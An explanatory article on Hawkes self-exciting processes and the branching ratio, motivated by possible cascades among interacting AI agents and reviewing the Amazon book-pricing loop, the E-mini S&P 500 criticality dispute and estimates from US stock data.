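# How close populations of interacting AI agents come to self-exciting cascades

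## Self-exciting cascades and the branching ratio

In a self-exciting system, each event makes further events more likely for a while. Earthquakes set off aftershocks, posts on a social network draw replies, and a forced sale in a market can push the price down far enough to force another. The usual measure is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Chains of events die out when the ratio is below 1, but above 1 some grow until something outside the process stops them. Most estimates come from automated financial markets, where they are often high and sometimes close to 1. Measurements are fewer and much newer for populations of AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions by themselves, such as posting, trading or calling other programs.

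In the spring of 2011, two Amazon sellers drove each other's prices up in a runaway loop. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and found used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at more than $1.7 million each. Eisen then tracked the prices of the new copies, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and ten rounds raised bordeebook's price from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

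Neither rule looks reckless by itself. One seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the other. Eisen guessed that the other, bordeebook, did not own the book and needed a margin to buy it elsewhere if an order came in. The price rose because the product of the two factors was above 1. If bordeebook's markup had been under about 0.17%, the product would have been below 1 and the same two programs would have slowly lowered the price.

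AI agents raise the question again because they could create loops like this in many places at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, argue that once many agents share one foundation model (a general-purpose AI model on which others build) and their actions interact, the main concern shifts from the failure of a single agent to the behaviour of the whole population. Bank runs and flash crashes (large price falls that happen and mostly reverse within minutes) are not new. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies as new the speed and scale that such loops could reach outside high-frequency trading, as businesses deploy agents that sell and consumers deploy agents that buy.

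### The Hawkes process

The Amazon loop ran like clockwork, with one reaction per round and always of the same size. Most populations are messier: a post may draw no reply or forty. The standard model for this case comes from Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, and now bears his name. It gives the rate of events at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

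where the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier events. The baseline rate μ is the rate of outside events, those that no earlier event in the system triggered (the technical literature calls them immigrants). The function φ, the kernel, says how strongly an event raises the rate of later events, and for how long. Its total area is the branching ratio:

n = ∫ φ(u) du, taken from zero to infinity.

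The branching ratio n does not measure how fast a cascade unfolds. If each event adds 0.9 events per minute to the rate, and this addition fades exponentially with a time constant of one minute, then n = 0.9. A jump sixty times as high that fades sixty times as fast gives the same n. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* that some earthquakes have aftershocks for ten years or more. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) fitted a decay time of about 167 microseconds to the data feed of a futures exchange. Anyone who hopes to stop a cascade by hand needs to know the kernel as well as n.

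The most useful way to picture the process is as a set of family trees. Hawkes and Oakes, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, proved that any stationary self-exciting process (one whose statistics do not drift over time) with a finite rate has this form. Each outside event founds a cluster. It triggers a random number of direct offspring, following a Poisson distribution with mean n, and each of these does the same in its turn. Generation k of the cluster then contains nᵏ events on average, so for n below 1 the mean size of a whole cluster, founder included, is

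1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

Outside events arrive at rate μ and each starts a cluster of 1/(1 − n) events on average, so the mean rate of events is μ/(1 − n). Hawkes reached the same result by averaging the rate equation, which gives Λ = μ + nΛ for the long-run rate Λ.

The branching ratio n is also the share of all events that are triggered by earlier ones. Outside events occur at rate μ out of a total of μ/(1 − n), so they make up a share 1 − n of all events, and triggered events make up the remaining n. With n = 0.8, four events in five would not have happened without an earlier one. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used this identity to interpret n as the degree to which a market's past activity drives its current activity.

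The identity holds only if the baseline rate is constant and n stays below 1, and real systems may not meet these conditions. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) examines records that pass through a period with n = 1.35 before activity subsides. Triggered events made up a median 92% of all events in these records, so an analyst who assumed a steady process would infer n = 0.92. A high share of triggered events is therefore weaker evidence about how far a system is from instability than the identity suggests.

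### Why 0.99 is so far from 0.9

Near the threshold, the mean cluster size is a poor guide to the size of any one cluster. With Poisson offspring, the standard deviation of the cluster size is √(n/(1 − n)³), which grows faster than the mean as n approaches 1. Maciejewski also derived that the distribution falls off slowly, as the power −3/2 of the size, up to a size of roughly 1/(1 − n)², and exponentially beyond it.

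| Branching ratio n | Mean cluster size | Standard deviation | Outside events that trigger nothing | Size where the exponential fall begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | about 4 |
| 0.59 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 55% | about 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | about 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% | about 10,000 |

Raising n from 0.5 to 0.59 adds less than half an event to the average cluster, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. Average cluster size is inversely proportional to 1 − n, which shrinks by less than a fifth in the first case and tenfold in the second.

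Measurement error also matters more as n approaches 1. If an estimate of 0.5 could be off by 0.05 either way, the mean cluster size is between 1.8 and 2.2 events. With the same error, an estimate of 0.95 is consistent with a mean of 10 events, any larger mean, or no finite mean. This is one reason analysts of market data have argued so long over small differences in n.

Typical activity gives little warning that a population is close to self-exciting cascades. At n = 0.99, more than a third of outside events trigger nothing, and the median cluster has two events, the same as at n = 0.9. The difference is in the rare large cascades. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) shows this pattern in a simulation of simple agents. In Schelling's model, residents of a grid move when too few of their neighbours are of their own type, and each departure may leave someone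 else dissatisfied. The simulation relocated one contented resident at a time, 2,000 times at each setting, and counted the moves that followed. Over the lower range of the threshold at which residents become dissatisfied, the mean cascade size was within 15% of 1/(1 − n). The median cascade was a single move at every setting. Running a few dozen disturbances on an agent population and finding them all harmless would therefore provide very little evidence about n.

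### Several kinds of agent

Populations of agents are rarely uniform, and events of one kind can trigger events of another. The model then replaces the single n with a matrix, in which each entry is the average number of events of kind i that one event of kind j directly triggers. Stability depends on the matrix's spectral radius, its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which successive generations grow or shrink once the mix of kinds has settled. The threshold is again 1, as *Generating Functions and Stability Study of Multivariate Self-Excited Epidemic Processes* (2011) sets out.

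Take a platform with trading agents and posting agents. Suppose that a trade triggers on average 0.5 further trades and 0.4 posts, and that a post triggers 0.5 further posts and 0.4 trades:

| | Trades triggered | Posts triggered |
|---|---|---|
| By one trade | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| By one post | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When tested alone, the trading agents have a branching ratio of 0.5 and an average cluster size of two events, and so do the posting agents. When the two groups run together, each event triggers 0.9 others on average, the spectral radius is 0.9, and the average cascade has ten events. Adding up the powers of the table over all rounds of triggering splits that total by kind. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) calls this sum the spillover multiplier. A cascade that starts with a trade contains on average 5.6 trades, including the first,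 and 4.4 posts.

Watching trades on the live platform would help only partly. Some trades lead to posts that lead to more trades, and an observer who saw only the trades would count these indirect paths as trades triggering trades. They add 0.4 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the ratio of 0.5, where 2 is the size of a cluster of posts. The apparent ratio would then be 0.82, which is closer to the true ratio than 0.5 but still too low.

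Weak links between different kinds of agents also add up. Suppose each event triggers, on average, 0.5 further events among agents of the same kind and 0.05 among agents of each other kind. The spectral radius is then 0.55 with two kinds of agents and reaches 1 with eleven. This assumes that adding kinds does not weaken the existing links, as it would if agents divided the same attention among more agents.

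The spectral radius can also mislead, because a system in which triggering runs one way can amplify strongly while it is far from the threshold, as *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) describes. Suppose that one order from a coordinating agent triggers on average 0.5 further orders and four actions by worker agents, that each action triggers 0.5 further actions, and that nothing the workers do affects the coordinator. The spectral radius is only 0.5, yet one outside order leads on average to two orders, counting itself, and sixteen actions. A radius below 1 guarantees that the cascade will end, but the cascade may do a good deal of damage first.

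### Epidemics, feedback loops and values above 1

Two older quantities resemble the branching ratio. One is the reproduction number of an epidemic, R. For agents, R is the average number of others to which one affected agent passes a behaviour or a fault. Hawkes had already proposed epidemics as a use for his process, and *SIR-Hawkes* (Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) showed an exact link to the textbook epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The expected rate of new infections in that model equals the event rate of a finite-population Hawkes process with an exponential kernel, and the branching ratio, n, equals the reproduction number at the start of the epidemic.

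The equality holds because each individual in that model acts only once. When agents act repeatedly, R and n can differ. If each affected agent writes five posts and passes the behaviour to an average of 0.8 other agents, R is 0.8. An outbreak then involves an average of five agents and 25 posts. All but the first post are triggered, so n counted in posts is 24/25, or 0.96. R and n reach 1 together, but below 1 they should not be used interchangeably.

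The branching ratio is also related to the gain of a feedback loop, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied on each trip round the loop. In the Amazon pricing loop, the gain was 1.268. Below 1, the algebra is the same as for clusters, so a disturbance of one unit adds up to 1/(1 − gain). Above 1, the two differ because a fixed loop has no randomness, and the book's price was certain to rise in every round. In a Hawkes process with n = 1.268, any event may trigger no others, and about 61% of the cascades that start from a single event die out by chance. The other 39% keep growing. A few cascades that die out are therefore poor evidence that n is below 1.

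Nothing grows for ever in a finite system. In the version of the process that Rizoiu and colleagues built, the rate of events shrinks in proportion to the part of the population that has not yet acted. Triggering weakens as the cascade proceeds, and once a share 1 − 1/n of the population has acted, each event triggers fewer than one other. For n = 2 that happens at the halfway mark. Momentum carries the cascade some way beyond: with n = 1.268, a cascade that takes off in a large population ends when about 39% of its members have acted. (That this figure equals the chance of taking off is a property of the Poisson model and no slip.)

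A cascade tends to reach either most of the population or very little of it. Rizoiu and colleagues used the model to calculate the distribution of final sizes for one cascade of tweets about a news story, with the population set at 80 users. After the first tweet, the distribution had one peak near zero and another near 65, and nobody could have told which outcome was coming. After 27 tweets, only the upper peak was left.

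People retweet a given message once, so a cascade of retweets can run out of people to continue it. Programs can act repeatedly, so a cascade among them need not end this way. It may instead end when the programs reach a cap on requests, when an account is empty or, as on Amazon, when a person notices.

### Triggering and common shocks

Bursts of activity can also occur when no agent's action triggers another's. Suppose a central bank announces an unexpected rise in interest rates, and a hundred trading programs with the same rule all sell within a second. No sale caused another, because each program would have sold even if it had been alone in the market. This is a common shock, an outside cause that makes many agents act alike at once. In the record, however, it looks just like a cascade, and a Hawkes model with a constant baseline rate will tend to attribute one sale to the outside cause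 and the other 99 to triggering.

In his founding paper, Hawkes took a self-exciting process with an exponential kernel and constructed a second process with the same average rate and the same correlations between events at every time lag. In the second process, events never influence one another, and external factors make the rate fluctuate at random. A statistical method that relies only on the average rate and these correlations cannot tell the two processes apart, no matter how long the record is.

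Hawkes noted that when the outside driver is visible, its correlation with later events can help show whether those events trigger one another or follow the driver. In practice, this means logging the news, prices and instructions that agents receive along with what they do. A more direct method is to hold back one agent's action and see whether the others act less. This is possible with software agents, at least in a laboratory, because the same population can be started twice from the same state, while a trading day can't be rerun.

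Common shocks and self-exciting cascades need different remedies. Nagaraj and Lee treat them separately, with common shocks setting a systemic floor and a spectral radius governing the cascades. In their account, splitting a fleet of agents into segments or making the agents less alike affects how far a fault spreads from one to the next, but only prevention or cutting the common exposure changes the floor. A delay on replies between agents would lower n but would not stop a hundred programs from responding to the same announcement.

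Sometimes a common shock is part of a feedback loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a seller who lowers a price slightly, causing a large population of buying agents to switch to that seller simultaneously. The buyers have not influenced one another, but the seller reacts to the rush, and that reaction is a new signal to every buyer. Measuring only direct influence between buyers would give a branching ratio of zero, even though the loop through the seller's price could have a gain above 1.

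## S&P 500 futures, 1998 to 2011: the dispute over how close markets are to criticality

Two research groups estimated n from the price changes of the same futures contract over almost the same years. One found that n rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, while the other found that it was about 1 throughout. The average cluster size is four events at n = 0.75 and infinite at n = 1, which physicists call criticality. The groups disagree mainly over whether slow swings in market activity come from triggering or from outside causes.

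Both groups studied the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract on the future level of an index of large American companies. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced it in 1997 in a size that suited small investors, and it became one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world. Both groups counted every change in the mid-price as an event, and a different definition would have given a different n. The mid-price lies halfway between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller asks. It is less noisy than the price of the last trade, which jumps back and forth as buyers and sellers take turns, even when neither quote moves.

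### Short windows and an exponential kernel

Filimonov and Sornette published the first estimates in 2012. Their data covered 24.3 million mid-price changes during regular trading hours from January 1998 to August 2010. They assumed a constant baseline and an exponential kernel, φ(u) = nβe^(−βu), so an event's influence fades with a time constant of 1/β. They fitted this model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, which they moved forward five minutes at a time.

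The windows had to be short because a constant baseline is a fair approximation only while trading activity changes little, and trading is busy at the opening, slack around lunch and busy again towards the close. The windows also had to hold enough events for a reliable fit. Ten minutes contained 150 price changes on average in 1998 and 890 in 2008.

Within each window Filimonov and Sornette used maximum likelihood. This method starts from trial values of μ, n and β, which together give the model's event rate λ(t) at every moment of the window. It then scores them by

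log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt,

where the sum runs over the events and the integral over the whole window. The sum is large if the model's rate was high at the moments when events occurred. The integral penalises a rate that is high all the time. A computer adjusts the three values until the score stops improving. Events that come in tight bunches lead to a high n, and events scattered at random lead to an n near 0.

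The data gave times only to the nearest second, so Filimonov and Sornette placed each event at a random time within its second and repeated the fit 50 times. To check the model, they re-measured time on a clock that runs faster when the predicted rate is higher. If the model is right, events on this clock arrive purely at random, at an average of one per unit of time. This test rejected the model in 0.12% of the 10-minute windows, 1.64% of the 20-minute windows and 12.64% of the 30-minute windows. It rejected the model in more than half of the one-hour windows, mainly because activity changes too much in an hour for a constant baseline rate to fit.

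The two-month average of n was near 0.3 from early 1998 to mid-2000. It climbed to 0.6 by the third quarter of 2002 and to 0.7 by the end of 2006, then settled between 0.7 and 0.8. A larger number of price changes could not explain the rise, which disappeared when Filimonov and Sornette kept each day's number of changes but placed them at random times within the day.

They linked it instead to automated trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had authorised electronic exchanges in 1998, and by 2009 industry estimates put high-frequency trading at more than 60% of trading in US markets. They also thought their values of n were probably too low. A price change just before a window opens can trigger others inside it, and the fit counts these as outside events. (They used the same method within single days in 2010, including the day of a flash crash.)

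### A kernel with a long tail

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, objected to the exponential kernel because it has a single time scale, whereas busy and quiet spells in markets persist over minutes, days and months. The three researchers, at the Paris investment firm Capital Fund Management, used a power-law kernel instead. Beyond a short cut-off τ₀, an event's influence falls with elapsed time u as u^−(1+ε).

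The two kernels differ greatly at long delays. With ε = 0.15, an event's influence after ten minutes is 1/14 of what it was after one minute. With an exponential kernel whose time constant is one minute, the fraction is about 1/8,000.

Hardiman and colleagues also used maximum likelihood, but on two-month windows from 1998 to 2011. They joined the regular trading hours of successive days into one continuous record and weighted events to remove the average pattern of the trading day. The estimates of n fluctuated around 1 throughout, and ε stayed near 0.15. But the cut-off τ₀, the shortest time in which one price change sets off another, fell exponentially, roughly in line with Moore's law, by which computers double in speed every 18 months.

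They then estimated the kernel without choosing its shape in advance, a method known as non-parametric estimation. It takes four steps:

1. Divide the record into short intervals and count the events in each.
2. For every time lag, measure the covariance between counts that far apart, which is high if a busy interval tends to have another busy one at that distance.
3. Take the Fourier transform of these covariances, which breaks them down by frequency ω.
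4. Solve for the kernel, using a relation that holds in any stationary Hawkes process, ν̂(ω) = Λ/|1 − φ̂(ω)|², and the fact that events can influence only later ones. Here ν̂ and φ̂ are the transforms of the covariances and the kernel, and Λ is the average event rate.

The kernels for 1998, 2006 and 2009 all followed the power law with ε near 0.15 for lags up to about 1,000 seconds. For longer lags, up to about 40 trading days, the kernel estimated from counts over the full fourteen years declined more steeply, with ε near 0.45. The kernel's total area was again 1.

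At zero frequency, the same relation gives Λ/(1 − n)² as the sum of the covariances over all lags. If the covariances fade so slowly that this sum is infinite, while the average rate Λ is finite, then n must be 1. Slowly fading correlations are among the best-documented features of markets, so Hardiman and colleagues expected other actively traded markets to be critical too.

If n were exactly 1, outside events would have to become a vanishing share of the total, because the long-run event rate, μ/(1 − n), can be finite at n = 1 only if μ is zero. Mathematicians had already proved that such a process can exist. Hardiman and colleagues suggested that an n very slightly below 1 might describe a market better. They acknowledged that nobody had a detailed explanation of why markets should be at this critical point.

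To explain the rise reported in 2012, they simulated markets in which n was 1 in every year and only the cut-off shrank. They then applied the 2012 procedure, with its exponential kernel, 30-minute windows and random scattering of events within each second. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily from 1998, much like the original ones.

Faster reactions bring more of the triggering inside the half-hour window. With a power law that starts at τ₀ and has ε = 0.15, the share of triggering that takes longer than a time T is (τ₀/T)^0.15. If τ₀ is 3 seconds, 38% of triggered events come more than half an hour after the event that triggered them. If τ₀ is 0.03 seconds, only 19% do. The part of n within the window therefore grows from 0.62 to 0.81, although n is 1 in both cases.

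### An estimate from the mean and the variance

Fits of this kind depend on the chosen kernel and on a numerical search that can go wrong. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, proposed a much simpler estimate. It requires only counting the events in many windows of equal length W and taking the mean and variance of the counts:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

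The formula follows from the picture of family trees when W is so long that nearly every cluster falls entirely within one window. Clusters start at rate μ and have an average size of 1/(1 − n), so the mean count is μW/(1 − n). The variance of the count is μW times the average squared cluster size, which equals the variance of the cluster size plus the square of its mean: n/(1 − n)³ + 1/(1 − n)² = 1/(1 − n)³. Dividing the variance of the count by its mean leaves 1/(1 − n)², and solving for n gives the formula.

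Without triggering, the variance equals the mean and n is 0. If the variance is sixteen times the mean, n is 0.75. Windows that are too short split clusters, which makes the estimate of n too low. Very long windows leave too few samples to measure the variance well.

Hardiman and Bouchaud used this formula to reproduce both groups' results by changing only the window length. With 30-second windows, n rose after 1998, as in the 2012 results. When they halved the window every 18 months to match the increasing speed of trading, n stayed flat. In the 2010 data, n approached 1 as the window W lengthened, with 1 − n shrinking roughly as W^−0.37.

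Hardiman and Bouchaud removed the average daily pattern, but their approach treats every other slow change in market activity as the result of triggering. They noted this assumption, and it is the weakest point in the case for criticality.

### How a changing baseline imitates triggering

A process with no triggering can have a baseline that alternates between quiet windows, which average 100 events, and busy windows, which average 300. Within each kind of window, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance equals their mean.

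Over all windows the mean is 200. The variance has two parts. The random scatter within each kind of window contributes (100 + 300)/2 = 200, and the difference between the two kinds contributes 100² = 10,000, because each lies 100 away from the overall mean. The total is 10,200, and the estimate is

n ≈ 1 − √(200/10,200) ≈ 0.86.

Every event came from outside, but an analyst would conclude that 86% were triggered and that the average cluster had about seven events. Analyzing the quiet and busy windows separately would have given an estimate of 0 for each. Much smaller swings also inflate the estimate, with averages of 190 and 210 giving an n of 0.18.

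Longer windows make the error worse, as long as each quiet or busy spell lasts at least a whole window. If the spells are long enough for windows ten times as long, with 1,000 and 3,000 events, the estimate rises to 0.96. The estimate of n should therefore approach 1 as the windows grow, both for a critical process and for one with no triggering and a slowly changing baseline.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, made this the main point of their reply. The daily number of mid-price changes varied by a factor of two to five within the two-month windows they examined. To test how this variation affects the fit, they replaced each trading day's price changes with events placed purely at random, on average as many as the real day had, and fitted a Hawkes process to two months at a time. Although the true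 n was 0, the estimates were around 1 for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012. Leaving out unusually short trading days lowered the estimates, but they stayed above 0.8 and were close to 1 after 2007.

In another version of the test, they added mild triggering, with n = 0.3 and an exponential kernel that decayed over ten seconds. The fitted n was often above 1, and the fitted ε lay between 0.1 and 0.3, similar to the value Hardiman and colleagues had found in the real market. The usual test of fit did not reject the result. A long power-law tail in the fitted kernel therefore does not prove that events trigger one another over long periods.

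The test shows that day-to-day swings are enough to produce an estimate near 1, but not where the swings come from, since triggering that lasts for days would also produce them. Some swings have a known cause, however. On 18 September 2007 the US Federal Reserve lowered its interest rate to 4.75%, when investors had expected 5%, and the number of price changes jumped at about two in the afternoon. Subtracting the average daily pattern does not remove the spike from a common shock like this, so a fit with a constant baseline counts much of it as triggering. Filimonov and Sornette had excluded days with scheduled economic announcements from their study.

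### Time stamps, outliers and competing solutions

The data feed creates some of the bunching that a fit can mistake for triggering. The exchange sends price updates in packets, and the data provider stamps them when it receives or stores them. In one day's data from October 2002, the packets were on average about a second apart. Hardiman and colleagues had scattered events with the same time stamp within one millisecond, which is far too narrow if the events occurred over a second. Filimonov and Sornette simulated this mistake with about seven events a second. The fit gave an n of 0.856 both for a process with no triggering and for one with a true n of 0.5. By 2010 the uncertainty in time stamps had fallen to tens of milliseconds.

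Unusually long gaps between events are another source of error. Filimonov and Sornette simulated a process with n = 0.7 and replaced 1% of the gaps with gaps twice as long as the longest one. A power-law fit then gave an n of about 0.98, while an exponential fit still gave about 0.7. In the E-mini data, only 0.1% to 0.4% of gaps were at least twice as long as the 99th percentile, so the effect there may be smaller. However, the longest gaps in the E-mini data were more than ten times the 99th percentile, compared with only about three times in simulated Hawkes processes.

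The estimate of n also depends on the kernel's shape at short delays. Fitting Hardiman and colleagues' power-law kernel to a process simulated with a slightly different one raised the estimate by about 0.2, enough to make a true value of 0.8 look critical. Two months of data also cannot confirm the kernel's long tail. With a cut-off of one second and ε = 0.15, 5% of the triggering comes more than 488 trading days after the original event, and the last 1% comes after more than 57,000 trading days, or about 230 years.

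On another point, Hardiman and Bouchaud had the better answer. For March and April 2001, the likelihood peaks at both n = 0.08 and n = 1.11. Filimonov and Sornette noted that the peak at 0.08 is higher and argued that Hardiman and colleagues had stopped at the wrong one. Hardiman and Bouchaud replied that the higher peak mostly reflects artificial bunching within a millisecond, caused by packets and random scattering, and that the peak at 1.11 describes the market better.

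The fitted values at the higher peak show that the lower peak is the one to use. At the higher peak, the kernel's cut-off is 0.0003 seconds, but the event times were random within each millisecond. The n of 0.08 also disagrees with Filimonov and Sornette's own earlier estimates, which were rising from 0.3 to 0.6 at the time. However, a fit at the lower peak still counts changes in the baseline as triggering.

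### Fits that let the baseline vary

One remedy is to estimate the baseline's changes along with the triggering. *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014) recommended this for both groups' studies of the E-mini. The usual procedure is expectation maximisation, which works back from the events to their probable family trees:

1. Start with a guess for the baseline in each part of the record and for the kernel.
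2. For each event, divide the rate at that moment into the part due to the baseline and the parts due to each earlier event. If the baseline contributes two events per minute and earlier events contribute six, the event counts as one quarter outside and three quarters triggered.
3. Add up these fractions. The outside fractions in each part of the record give a new baseline there, and the triggered fractions, divided by the number of possible parents, give a new n.
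4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

A baseline flexible enough to follow every bump in the record would leave no events to attribute to triggering. Analysts therefore fit several versions and compare them by an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each additional parameter.

Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, argued that trends, shocks and shifts in the data often create a false impression of strong and long-lasting triggering. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, then applied expectation maximisation to the E-mini and the euro–dollar exchange rate. They let the baseline change either in steps or along a smooth curve. The estimated n depended little on window length and was usually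 far from 1.

Sornette and colleagues also measured the error from assuming a constant baseline. It was small for windows of up to two hours but reached 0.3 for windows of several days. The short windows in the 2012 study were therefore much less prone to this error than the two-month windows in the 2013 study. For periods of months, the team modelled the number of events in successive intervals instead of their exact times, and again rejected criticality.

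These results are strong evidence against n near 1 for triggering that takes minutes or hours, but they are less decisive for triggering that takes days or weeks. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* points out that the data alone cannot distinguish triggering from a changing baseline when the baseline varies as quickly as the triggering fades, or when the baseline's shape is unrestricted. Distinguishing them then requires information from outside the record, such as a log of the news.

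The strength of triggering may also vary over time. The same work simulated records in which n was 1.35 for a spell. Fitting them with a constant n gave a median estimate of 0.96, although n averaged only 0.79 over time. The work lists near-critical estimates for financial markets, including Sornette's own, as candidates for reanalysis. A market where n is usually well below 1 but briefly rises above it would need different precautions from one where n is always 0.96.

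| Year | Source | Length of window | Method | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Filimonov and Sornette | 10 to 30 minutes | Maximum likelihood, exponential kernel, constant baseline | 0.3, rising to 0.7–0.8 |
| 2013 | Hardiman and colleagues | Two months | Maximum likelihood, power-law kernel, average daily pattern removed | About 1 throughout |
| 2014 | Hardiman and Bouchaud | 30 seconds | Mean and variance of counts | Rising, as in 2012 |
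| 2014 | Hardiman and Bouchaud | Increasing without limit | Mean and variance of counts, average daily pattern removed | Approaches 1 |
| 2020 | Sornette and colleagues | Up to several days | Expectation maximisation, varying baseline | Usually far from 1 |

### What each side has conceded

In 2013, Hardiman and colleagues agreed that triggering within half an hour had increased and disputed only that total triggering had. A year later, Hardiman and Bouchaud added that markets are critical only if a Hawkes process describes them exactly. A Hawkes process adds up the effects of separate events, but in a real market the effect of one event may depend on what else is happening. If so, an n of 1 might be only the best fit within the wrong model.

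Filimonov and Sornette conceded that their estimates cover triggering only over tens of minutes or less, and that short records bias n downward. They considered it very difficult, if not impossible, to measure triggering over long periods reliably from high-frequency data. When they fitted two-month windows themselves and used the highest peak of the likelihood, they obtained values of n between about 0.8 and 1.1 for the years after 2006. They attributed such values to the biases they had described, but the figures show that the choice of peak matters little in those years.

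Both groups also believe that markets generate much of their own activity. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) describes it as widely accepted that news directly explains only a small fraction of price movements. Earlier price changes did not necessarily trigger all the rest, because some outside causes are never reported, such as a pension fund selling because it needs cash.

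### Did automated trading raise n?

If n was already close to 1 in 1998, automation cannot have brought it there, because high-frequency trading still accounted for less than 10% of orders for US shares in the early 2000s. By Hardiman and colleagues' estimates, the growth of high-frequency trading left n unchanged but shortened the time over which triggering happens.

If their estimates are too high, the increase that Filimonov and Sornette found within short windows still needs an explanation. The simulations with a constant n of 1 showed that faster reactions alone could produce it. Faster reactions could also produce it at a lower n if some triggering initially took longer than the window.

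High-frequency trading also explains the timing of the rise in n poorly. Estimates of n doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 between 2000 and 2002, when such trading was still rare. High-frequency trading grew by about 164% between 2005 and 2009, while n rose by no more than about 0.1. Other kinds of automated trading may have spread earlier, but the 2012 study did not measure how much of the trading in the E-mini was automated. Its evidence for a link is that automated trading and n both rose over the same decade.

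The 2012 method would have missed the fastest reactions because it scattered events at random within each second, which hides whether one followed another by a few milliseconds. When Hardiman and Bouchaud instead scattered the 2010 events within a millisecond, the fitted time constant was about 10 milliseconds. Some of this apparent fast clustering may come from events being bunched in packets, since time stamps were still uncertain by tens of milliseconds.

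Somewhat better evidence for a link between automated trading and n comes from differences within the day. Using a model with a varying baseline, Sornette and colleagues found that n appeared higher when automated decisions dominated the market and there was little fundamental news or trading. But those hours also differ in other ways, including who is trading. A convincing test would compare similar markets that have different shares of automated trading at the same time.

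The evidence for shorter reaction times is stronger, and both groups accept that short-term triggering increased. Hardiman and colleagues concluded that bursts of activity were as inevitable in 1998 as in 2011 but could unfold much faster by 2011. Replacing people with faster AI agents could likewise speed up cascades without making them larger, which would leave much less time for a person to step in.

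## Shares, Bitcoin and electricity: estimates published in 2026

Both groups that studied the E-mini counted changes in the mid-price but disagreed about how to model them. In other markets, the choice of what to count can change the result severalfold. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Hyoeun Lee, 2026) examines eight heavily traded US stocks from November 2016 to December 2017. About half of the price changes in the data were artefacts of combining quotes from several exchanges, and fitting a Hawkes model attributes them to triggering.

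### One price move, two events

Investors can trade the shares of a large US company on over a dozen exchanges. A central processor collects the quotes from all of them and publishes the highest bid and the lowest ask. The quotes arrive with slightly different delays. Lee illustrates the consequence with a stock whose price rises by one tick, the smallest step the rules allow, which is one cent here:

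| Time | Highest bid | Lowest ask | Mid-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20.00 | $20.01 | $20.005 |
| 7.9 seconds later | $20.01 | $20.01 | $20.010 |
| 0.6 milliseconds after that | $20.01 | $20.02 | $20.015 |

In the middle row the bid equals the ask, which traders call a locked market. A buyer has just bought the last shares on offer at $20.01 on one exchange, and at about the same moment a trader on another exchange has bid $20.01. The bid reaches the processor before the report of the sale, so for 0.6 milliseconds the feed still shows the sold shares as on offer. The feed's mid-price therefore changes twice, although the price has moved only once, from $20.005 to $20.015. A Hawkes process can explain two events this close together only by having the first trigger the second.

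On the day that Lee examined most closely, 96% of Intel's price moves went through a lock. Trades produce a similar artefact. When a buyer takes every share at the lowest ask and sellers replace them tens of microseconds later, the mid-price rises and immediately falls back. This adds two events to the data without a lasting change in the price.

There is strong evidence that locks come from the feed. An exchange cannot lock its own market, because its computer would match the two orders and execute a trade. When Lee rebuilt the quotes of four stocks for May 2017, all 69,848 locks involved two different exchanges. Ordering the quotes by the exchanges' own clocks removed between 20% and 48% of the locks and shortened the rest. But this did not solve the problem, because many of the locks turned into equally brief gaps between bid and ask.

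### Three times as much triggering

Lee therefore counted a price change only if the new level lasted at least one millisecond, and ignored locks of up to five milliseconds. These filters roughly halved the number of events. Lee then fitted a Hawkes process to each stock's raw and cleaned events in each month, with a kernel made of several exponentials and a baseline that could change every half hour.

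To compare the fits, Lee used the kernel mass within a fixed time H, which is the area under the kernel up to that delay:

n(H) = ∫ φ(u) du, taken from zero to H.

The mass within H is the average number of events that one event directly triggers within H, and it approaches n as H grows. For cleaned events, it excludes the first millisecond. The median mass within one second was 0.63 for raw events and 0.20 for cleaned ones. The raw value was typically 3.1 times the cleaned one, and at least 1.4 times for every stock and month. The first millisecond accounted for 0.46 of the raw 0.63.

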